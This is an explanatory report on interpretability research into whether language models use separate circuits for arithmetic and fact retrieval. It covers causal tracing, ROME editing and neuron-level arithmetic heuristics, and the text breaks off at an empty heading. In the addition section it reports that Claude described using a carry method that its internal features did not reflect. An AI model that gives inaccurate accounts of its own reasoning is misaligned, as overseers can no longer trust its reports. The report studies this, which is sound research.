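# Whether arithmetic and factual retrieval use separate circuits in language models

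## What would it mean for calculation and fact retrieval to use separate circuits?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", it will almost always continue with "Paris". Given "36 + 59 =", a reasonably capable model will continue with "95". To a person these look like different kinds of task, because the first requires recall and the second calculation. The model does both with the same weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the same fixed sequence of operations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, ask whether the two answers nonetheless depend on different parts of the network.

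In this report, *fact retrieval* means producing an answer that the model stored in its weights during training, such as the name of a capital city. *Calculation* means producing an answer by applying a rule to the inputs, such as adding two numbers.

### One pass through the model

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, such as from "France" to "is". It also contains an MLP, a feed-forward network made of neurons, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final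 position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and it normally outputs the token with the highest score.

A standard model runs every layer on both prompts, and no step checks whether the prompt is a sum and passes it to an adding unit. (Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLPs on each token, are a partial exception.) "Separate circuits" must therefore mean that different parts make the contributions that matter for each task, even though all the parts run. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is then a subgraph that is enough to produce a given behaviour.

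Some models have a single token for "95", while others split numbers into digits and produce the 9 first. Even to get that first digit, a model has to add the carry from 6 + 9, because 3 + 5 is only 8.

### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about it. He described a student who understands the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still draws no conclusion, and adding more truths of the same sort will not help, because the student lacks the ability to make the inference. "Knowing a rule is knowing how," Ryle concluded. The same could be said of addition, since a person could know many facts about carrying and still be unable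 to add.

Philosophers still dispute whether know-how differs from knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes "intellectualists", who hold that know-how is knowledge of facts grasped in a practical way. Carlotta Pavese, for example, models this practical grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can execute.

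Psychologists adopted the distinction before philosophers had settled it. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire used it to explain why amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed words while remembering little of what they had read. Squire and Zola (1996), in *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, later contrasted declarative memory with a broad nondeclarative category that includes motor skills, classification and the learning of artificial grammars. John Anderson's ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, stores facts in declarative memory and if–then rules in a separate procedural memory. One such rule might be "if the digits in this column come to more than nine, write the last digit and carry one". On Anderson's account, knowledge can also move from declarative to procedural memory, as practice gradually turns explicit instructions into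 automatic routines (Conway-Smith, 2026, *Metacognitive Skill Learning*).

A language model has no such pair of stores, so any division between facts and procedures inside one must have emerged in training.

Arithmetic is an awkward test case because people recall some answers and calculate others. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives both knowing that Albany is the capital of New York and knowing that 2 + 2 = 4 as examples of knowledge-that. The multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 has 81 entries, and most adults who went to school know 7 × 8 by heart. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and hardly anyone has seen 4,817 + 2,396 before. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* sets out an influential psychological theory that divides arithmetic in roughly this way, with small multiplications retrieved directly from memory and multi-digit additions requiring a person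 to manipulate the quantities.

The example "36 + 59 =" could involve calculation, fact retrieval or both. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so every sum may have appeared in a model's training text, perhaps many times. A correct "95" therefore doesn't prove that the model calculated it. Calculation, at least as schools teach it, also relies on stored facts, since adding the columns requires knowing that 6 + 9 is 15.

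Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, tested the distinction through language models' behavior rather than their internals. They used GPT-4 to split the reasoning behind each test question into independent facts and a general strategy, then gave other models one or the other as a hint and scored how far errors fell. The strategy helped more on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (a score of 5.14 against 2.15 for the facts). The facts helped more on the easiest level of MATH, a high-school set (3.36 against 0.89), though one might expect strategy to matter more in mathematics. These effects don't show which components a model uses for facts or strategy, because a hint supplies what the model lacks or fails to use.

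### Two patients and a double dissociation

Remembering an arithmetical answer and working one out might need different mechanisms. The best-known support for this idea comes from neurology. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described two patients in 1997, and *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) summarises what each could do.

One patient had a stroke in the left lenticular nucleus, deep beneath the cortex. This patient had trouble with rote arithmetic facts such as 3 × 3, and also with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers, judge which were close together, and do simple additions and subtractions. The other patient had Gerstmann's syndrome, which typically follows damage to the inferior parietal lobe. He still knew 2 + 2 and 3 × 3, but he got 75 per cent of simple subtractions wrong, with answers such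 as 6 − 3 = 7. When asked for the number halfway between two others, he was wrong 78 per cent of the time, and said that 3 was halfway between 4 and 8. His trouble was with numbers in particular, since he did quite well at finding the middle of two letters, days of the week or musical notes.

Either patient alone would prove little. If damage impairs subtraction and spares multiplication, subtraction may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. A second patient with the reverse pattern makes that explanation much less plausible, because the two tasks can't each be harder than the other. This pair of opposite patterns is called a double dissociation, and Bell and Halligan (2009) report that neuropsychologists treat it as evidence of two functionally independent processes. The two cases suggest only that each task needs something the other doesn't. The tasks could still share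 many processes, since both patients had to understand the question, keep the numbers in mind and give an answer.

The division put 3 × 3 with prayers and 6 − 3 with the sense of quantity, rather than separating arithmetic from everything else. If language models were organised in the same way, "7 × 8 =" would belong with "The capital of France is", and an experimenter who treated all arithmetic as calculation would mix the two processes they were trying to separate. Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000), in *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, concede that this division is a matter of degree, since some people may know familiar subtractions by rote and a person can always check a multiplication by working it out.

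Their theory implies that no patient should lose addition while keeping both multiplication and subtraction, because people can solve small additions either by rote or by quantity (6 + 5 as 6 + 4 + 1, say). Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, cites a report of three patients with specific impairments in simple addition, simple subtraction and simple multiplication respectively. This seems to fit better with the rival view of Michael McCloskey and his colleagues, who hold that all four operations draw on one abstract representation of number but that each has its own process, which damage can impair separately. *Single-digit arithmetic processing*, a lesion study of a group of patients, also linked deficits in multiplication, addition and subtraction to different sites, though only in patients with damage to the left hemisphere. Dowker also cautions, based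 on brain imaging, that most of the cortical areas active in arithmetic appear to support general operations of language, attention or memory as well. The human evidence is good that retrieval and calculation can be impaired separately, but it is much less clear how many separate processes there are, or whether any of them is used only for arithmetic.

### Four ways of looking inside a model

A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, but a researcher studying a language model can choose which part to disable, restore it afterwards, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts. Most experiments on facts and arithmetic use one or more of four techniques.

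**Activation patching** replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. In an example from Kisako and colleagues, "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are" and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". A researcher can run the model on both prompts, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and measure how far the logits shift from one verb to the other. A shift shows that the component carries information the answer depends on. Patching misses whatever the two prompts have in common. If the prompts are "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 52 =", a component that registers the task as addition has much the same value in both runs, so swapping it has little effect. The choice of the second prompt therefore limits what the experiment can find.

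**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model can then no longer name capitals, it needed that component, at least in its undamaged configuration. Ablation results can mislead in two common ways. Zeroing can push the residual stream outside the range that later layers were trained on, so performance collapses for reasons unrelated to the task. Other components may also compensate for the loss, so a harmless ablation doesn't prove that the component was doing nothing. Testing whether the circuits are separate also requires a control task, such as checking whether a model that can no longer name capitals after an ablation can still do sums.

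**Probing** involves recording a model's internal vectors, without changing the model, and training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from them, such as whether a sum involves a carry. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information in a readable form, but this does not show that later layers use it. Probes are therefore better for suggesting where to intervene than for explaining how the model produced its answer.

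**Steering** shifts the residual stream along a direction, meaning a line along which some property of the processing varies. One common method takes the average vector over prompts with the property, subtracts the average over prompts without it, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. If behaviour changes, the shift was enough to change it, but this does not show that the model normally uses that direction, and a strong enough push in almost any direction will spoil almost any output. Null results are even harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or a direction that exists only for prompts like those used to compute it.

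### Four things "separate" can mean

These techniques do not all test the same claim. Somebody who says that facts and arithmetic use separate circuits may mean any of the following:

- *Different components.* The heads, neurons or connections behind one answer are not the ones behind the other.
- *Different positions and layers.* The decisive work happens at different tokens in the prompt, or at different depths in the model.
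- *Independent failure.* Some damage impairs fact retrieval and spares calculation, and other damage does the reverse.
- *Independent control.* A direction that changes behaviour on one task leaves the other alone.

Each of these four kinds of separation can occur without the others. A layer's MLP applies the same weights at every token position, so it might help recall a fact about France at the token "France" and help compute a sum at the token "=". The two tasks would then use the same component at different positions. Two neurons in the same MLP can also act at the same position while each serves only one of the tasks. In that case, the tasks would overlap completely when compared by layer but not at all when compared by neuron, so a claim that they use different components means little unless it specifies the size of those components.

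The effect of damage also depends on how precisely it is targeted. Suppose one MLP serves both tasks but responds to different input patterns for each. Deleting the MLP ruins both tasks. Changing its weights only for the patterns that facts produce could ruin fact retrieval alone, and the reverse edit could ruin arithmetic alone, so a double dissociation can arise within a shared component. A double dissociation can also fail to appear when the components are almost entirely distinct. If both circuits pass their results to the same late layer, which turns them into tokens, damage to that layer impairs both fact retrieval and arithmetic.

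Steering a model along directions in its residual stream is even less informative about whether calculation and fact retrieval share components. Two circuits with no neurons in common may both read the same direction. For example, a direction that switches the output language could plausibly turn "Germany" into "Allemagne" and "ninety-five" into "quatre-vingt-quinze", even if separate circuits produced the two answers. A single component can also respond to two different directions, so that pushing along one changes how it handles facts without changing how it handles sums.

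### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers also use one word, faithfulness, for three unrelated properties.

*Circuit faithfulness* is a property of an explanation. It measures how much of the full model's performance on a task a circuit reproduces alone. Kisako and colleagues run the model on the original prompt but overwrite everything outside the circuit with values from the altered prompt. If *m* is the gap in logits between the right and the wrong answer, the score for one pair of prompts is

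$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

and the researchers average it over all pairs. Take a gap of 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the altered one and 2.8 with only the circuit intact. The score is 6.8 / 8, or 0.85, which happens to be the threshold that Kisako and colleagues set for one of their definitions of a circuit. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not a percentage in the ordinary sense. The same arithmetic also works for a circuit found on one task and run on another, which makes it one of the available measures of overlap.

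An answer shows *context faithfulness* if it follows the supplied text when that text conflicts with what the model has stored. For example, if a model is given a passage stating that France has moved its capital to Lyon and is then asked for the capital, "Lyon" is faithful to the context and "Paris" is not, although "Paris" is true. The term does not imply that an answer is honest or accurate.

*Chain-of-thought faithfulness* is the degree to which the reasoning a model writes before or after its answer reflects what determined that answer. A model may write "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" when a different internal process produced the 95. The arithmetic would be correct, but the explanation would be unfaithful because it misreports how the model reached its answer. A model that answers "Lyon" because the passage said so, and then cites its general knowledge of France, is faithful to its context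 but unfaithful in its reasoning. A direction that controls one of these properties therefore does not necessarily affect the other.

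## How does a language model retrieve a stored fact?

A model that has learned who owns Beats Music will continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It predicts that word at the last token, "by", which has no connection with Apple on its own. Information about Beats Music and ownership must therefore reach the last token from earlier in the prompt, and at some point the model must retrieve the owner's name from its weights.

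The usual account of how this happens has three steps. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set it out using this prompt as an example:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject's name.
2. Attention heads copy information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token.
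3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token pick out the owner from the vector at "Music" and write "Apple" into the residual stream.

A token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing in the input to the MLPs at "Music" indicates that the prompt will go on to mention ownership, so they have to supply many facts, most of which the model won't use. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the MLPs at "France" could in principle favour facts about capitals.

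### The MLP as a key-value memory

The first step requires MLPs to store facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to understand how they could. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP transforms its input vector **x** as follows:

$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

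Each neuron *i* has a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ, which are rows of the weight matrices *K* and *V*. The product **x** · **k**ᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The neuron applies the function *f*, which typically turns negative numbers into zero, to this match, then multiplies its value by the result and adds it to the residual stream. For the input (2, 1), a neuron with the key (1, 1) gets a match of 3 and adds three times its value. A neuron with the key (−1, 1) gets −1, which *f* turns into 0, so it adds nothing. If the first neuron's key matched vectors that represent Beats Music and its value raised the score of "Apple", the neuron would store the fact.

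To see what text the keys match, the researchers took 160 of them from a 16-layer model and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in those passages for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most matched the next word in its key's top passage up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance.

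These results don't support the idea that each fact has its own neuron. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. The formula isn't evidence that MLPs store facts either, because it only rewrites the matrix multiplication that any MLP of this design performs. A neuron could equally respond to "6 + 9" and promote answers ending in 5. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes knowledge retrieval as only "one interpretation" of such a layer.

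### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places where facts enter the computation. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

- In the *clean* run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors.
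- In the *corrupted* run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model usually loses the answer.
- In the *restored* run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer.

If *P* is the probability of the right answer *o* in the clean run and *P*∗ its probability in the corrupted run, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored vector are

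$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{restored}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring vectors at the prompt's last token also had a large effect in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there.

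In a further test, the researchers restored a clean vector but kept the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer, which suggests that those layers matter mainly because later MLPs process their output. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values had no similar effect.

Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP, using a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treated the MLP's second weight matrix *W* as a memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they calculated the key *k*∗ that the MLP produces for "Space Needle", found a value *v*∗ that would make the model answer "Paris", and replaced *W* with

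$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*∗ gives exactly *v*∗. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and minimises how much the edit disturbs other memories. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the model stores its facts.

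### How the answer reaches the last token

Causal tracing shows which vectors contain enough information to restore an answer, but not when information moves between tokens. In the 2023 paper, Geva and colleagues tested this by stopping the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens, in a band of neighbouring layers at a time. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, all of which the models answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the information about the subject does, whichever came first in the prompt.

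To find out what the subject's vector contained, the researchers converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off the early MLPs at the subject's position for ten layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

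This measure captures association rather than knowledge. GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, gave high scores to "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". Converting a vector into vocabulary scores is also only approximate, particularly in early layers.

For the third step, the researchers looked for layers whose output at the last token ranked the eventual answer first. At least one attention layer did so for 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, and at least one MLP for 31.3 per cent. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before attention extracted it, so the heads weren't just copying whatever ranked highest there.

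### Partial answers that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that retrieval is less selective than the third step suggests, where one operation seems to find the owner and discard everything else about Beats Music. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b. Because the conversion from the residual stream to logits is approximately linear, they could calculate how much each component directly raised or lowered the logit of each possible answer.

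On "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attended to the subject and promoted things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to the relation and promoted countries in general, including Italy and Spain. These relation heads behaved in much the same way whatever the subject was. With invented numbers, the contributions might look like this:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
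|---|---|---|---|
| Heads attending to "Colosseum" | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Heads attending to "country" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Sum | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The two groups of heads separate Italy from its competitors only when their outputs are added together. The researchers also found mixed heads, which attended to both parts of the prompt, and MLPs at the last token that promoted a whole category, such as sports, without favouring the correct member of it.

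Some of the subject heads extracted the same fact whether or not it answered the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promoted "basketball". Part of the selection therefore happens when the contributions add up, not inside any one head. The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Additive recall still seriously complicates ablation experiments. Removing one contributor might leave the right answer ahead by a smaller margin, and an experimenter who recorded only whether the model still output "Italy" would conclude that the component had played no part.

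### Where is the fact stored?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success meant that Meng and colleagues had found where the facts were stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer worked. If editing works by overwriting the stored fact, the two should be positively correlated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing layer 6 still achieved 99 per cent of the possible change on average.

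The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8. Part of the reason may be that ROME's success rate was over 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers found a relationship between tracing results and editing success in a variant of the task designed to resemble causal tracing, though the choice of layer still mattered much more. The results show that one can change a fact by editing a layer that did not store it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. They don't show that tracing finds the wrong places.

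Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the vectors at the subject's tokens after a given layer, so that every later layer received the same vectors, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model could still answer. On average this was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen. This fits the older finding that the model has assembled what it needs about the subject quite early.

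The researchers then tested which layers up to that point were necessary. For example, in a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced the values at some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel. The shortest routes they found usually involved several layers, but 33.1 per cent of Llama's routes and 78.6 per cent of Qwen's skipped at least one. If a fact is produced by several successive transformations, an edit could succeed by interrupting any necessary one, regardless of where the information came from.

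They also found a second, later route that could produce the answer for 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. It isn't clear whether the models normally use both routes or use the second only when an experimenter interferes with the first. Either way, such a backup route could make an ablation look harmless.

The division of work between MLPs and attention may also vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments on GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using 100 facts. In GPT and Llama, the early MLPs had the largest effects, as before. In Qwen and DeepSeek, restoring early attention had a larger effect than restoring early MLPs. The DeepSeek model reported in detail is a version of Qwen trained on another model's output, so it is not an independent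 second case. However, holding early attention to its corrupted outputs made little difference in these two models. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in that method, and a further test that set the outputs to zero again found a larger effect for attention.

There is reasonably good evidence that models gather information about a subject at the subject's own tokens, and that attention later carries some of it to the end of the prompt. The claim that facts are stored in particular MLPs has held up less well. It is much less certain which layers and components hold a given fact, and this may differ between facts and between models.

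### Retrieval in two hops

Some questions require one fact to find another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have retrieved Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two must often appear together in text.

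To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original model's MLPs with 30 million *features*. A feature is a unit that is active on only a small share of text and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced how features influenced one another on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

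Because the replacement model is only an approximation, they tested this diagram by intervening in Claude itself:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give completions that weren't capitals.
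- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, which the researchers had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The last result is the best evidence for two hops. The prompt still said "Dallas", and a direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce "Sacramento", so the intermediate state must have affected the answer. The experiment doesn't measure how much the direct route normally contributes. Similar swaps with places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

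The method can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another, which matters for the three-step account. The replacement model takes its attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

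Two-hop retrieval blurs the distinction between fact retrieval and calculation. Each hop retrieves something the model stored in training, but using the first hop's result as the input to the second is a small procedure, and it works whether that result is Texas or California.

### Lookup and routing

Some of this machinery stores facts, and some only moves information to where the model uses it. Enriching the subject is mostly lookup, because nothing in the words "Beats Music" implies Apple, so the association has to come from the weights. Carrying the relation to the last token is routing. Addition also requires routing, because the operands have to reach the token where the answer appears.

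Some of the attention heads that extract facts also seem to store them. When Geva and colleagues inspected the heads' weights in 2023, they found that for 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head's weights mapped a token of the subject's name straight to the answer. The relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe store more general information. They hold information about which words name countries, but none about a particular subject such as the Colosseum, so the model could use them to answer questions about many subjects.

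MLPs do more than look up stored facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised MLP working at the token "Jordan". The MLP combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, and the weights leading out of that feature add what the model has stored about him. Only the second operation is factual recall. Many tasks, including arithmetic, require combining inputs.

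Disabling a whole layer or head can remove a stored fact, the means of delivering it, or both. Suppose that a model can no longer name capitals or add numbers after a set of heads is disabled. The two tasks might depend on the same stored content, or the heads might equally have been delivering the word "capital" to the end of one prompt and the number "36" to the end of the other.

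## How does a language model calculate without writing out steps?

To complete "36 + 59 =", a model has to move information about both numbers to the last token and produce 95 from it. The first step is similar to moving information about France to the end of a question about its capital. The second step could be pure lookup, with a stored sum for every pair of numbers, or pure computation, with a general procedure that works equally well on numbers that weren't in its training data.

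Researchers have mostly found that models store many small regularities about numbers and combine them, which is something between recalling an answer and computing it from scratch. It is therefore more useful to ask what a model has stored, and how much it must still compute after looking that up, than to ask whether it recalls or computes.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement model from their Dallas-to-Austin analysis to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They recorded how active each feature was at the "=" token for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted the results on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and one that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 would appear as regularly spaced dots.

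For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- **Size.** Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 help to activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

Neither path produces 95 alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, since anything between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. In this simplified diagram, the model also doesn't need to carry the 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

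Lindsey and colleagues call the 6 + 9 feature a "lookup table" feature, and conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. That table has 100 entries instead of 10,000, and the model can use the entry for 6 + 9 in 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and many other sums. The size path has its own lookup feature, which covers a range of similar sums. On this account, the model looks up two partial answers and then has to combine them to get 95.

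The researchers also tested the 6 + 9 feature on a prompt where Claude had to add to predict a year. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determined the last digit.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features active when it produced the answer were the same ones as before and showed no sign of that method. Claude had presumably learned the explanation from text in which people describe how they add. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence about whether it retrieved the answer or calculated it.

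### A bag of heuristics

A replacement model's features only approximate the original model's computation, so it helps to check the neurons themselves. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines neurons in four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000 and so has to produce all the digits of an answer at once.

They began with activation patching. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output at one position with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If *r* is the original answer (158) and *r′* the other one (38), the component's effect is

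$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P_*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where *P* is a probability before the replacement and *P*∗ the probability after it. Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and halves that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two ratios are 3 and 2, so the effect is 1.5.

The resulting outline was fairly simple and agreed with earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues. The first MLP adds information about each number at that number's own position. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" token, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

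This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, but it still contained every MLP, so the test mainly showed that the model could do without most of its attention heads. The researchers also replaced the missing heads' outputs with averages over arithmetic prompts, and those averages could still carry the information that the task was arithmetic to later layers.

A more demanding test kept only some of the neurons in the later MLPs. About 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues then treated each of these neurons as a key with a value, examining what activated it and which answers it promoted. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range, so it gave some support to 158 and 30 other answers.

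They call such a rule a heuristic, and found several types:

- *Range:* a number in the problem, or the result, falls within an interval.
- *Modulo:* a number or the result leaves a particular remainder, as when the first number is even.
- *Digit pattern:* a number or the result has, for example, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units.
- *Identical numbers:* both numbers are the same, which in subtraction makes the answer 0.
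- *Several results:* the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers. They defined this type only for division.

A heuristic that leaves many answers open can still be useful when combined with others. Suppose one group of neurons promotes results from 90 to 99, another promotes odd results and a third promotes multiples of 5. The numbers 85, 90 and 97 each satisfy two of these rules, but only 95 satisfies all three. Similarly, Chughtai and colleagues found that separate contributions for "Colosseum" and "country" add up to "Italy".

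To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers compared the prompts that fitted a candidate heuristic with the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much each one promoted the correct answer. If the two sets of prompts overlapped by at least 60 per cent, they counted the neuron as implementing the heuristic. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

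A threshold of 60 per cent is harder to reach by chance for some rules than for others. Few problems have results within a particular range of ten numbers, so two lists would rarely overlap that much by chance. But half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron whose activity was unrelated to evenness would still score about 50 per cent. The researchers also devised the types by looking at the neurons' activity, and they acknowledge that human ideas about what counts as a pattern may have influenced the result.

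The ablation experiments are better evidence. In one, researchers switched off all the neurons for a single heuristic, then tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that fitted, and by less on the others. Accuracy on the problems that fitted did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

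In the other experiment, the researchers chose neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to each problem and switched them off. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in the earlier versions they tested. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training, but they could only examine versions that were already good at arithmetic.

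Llama's mistakes seem to come less from missing heuristics than from heuristics that are too weak. Problems it got wrong had more of the relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use heuristics, which they describe as memorised rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. That description is reasonable, but a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 already depends on both numbers, so some calculation must take place before or within it. Estimating the size of the result could be quite easy. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and if the residual stream records the size of each number along a line, a weighted sum can approximate their total or difference. Last digits are harder to calculate because they return to 0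 after 9.

### Numbers as angles

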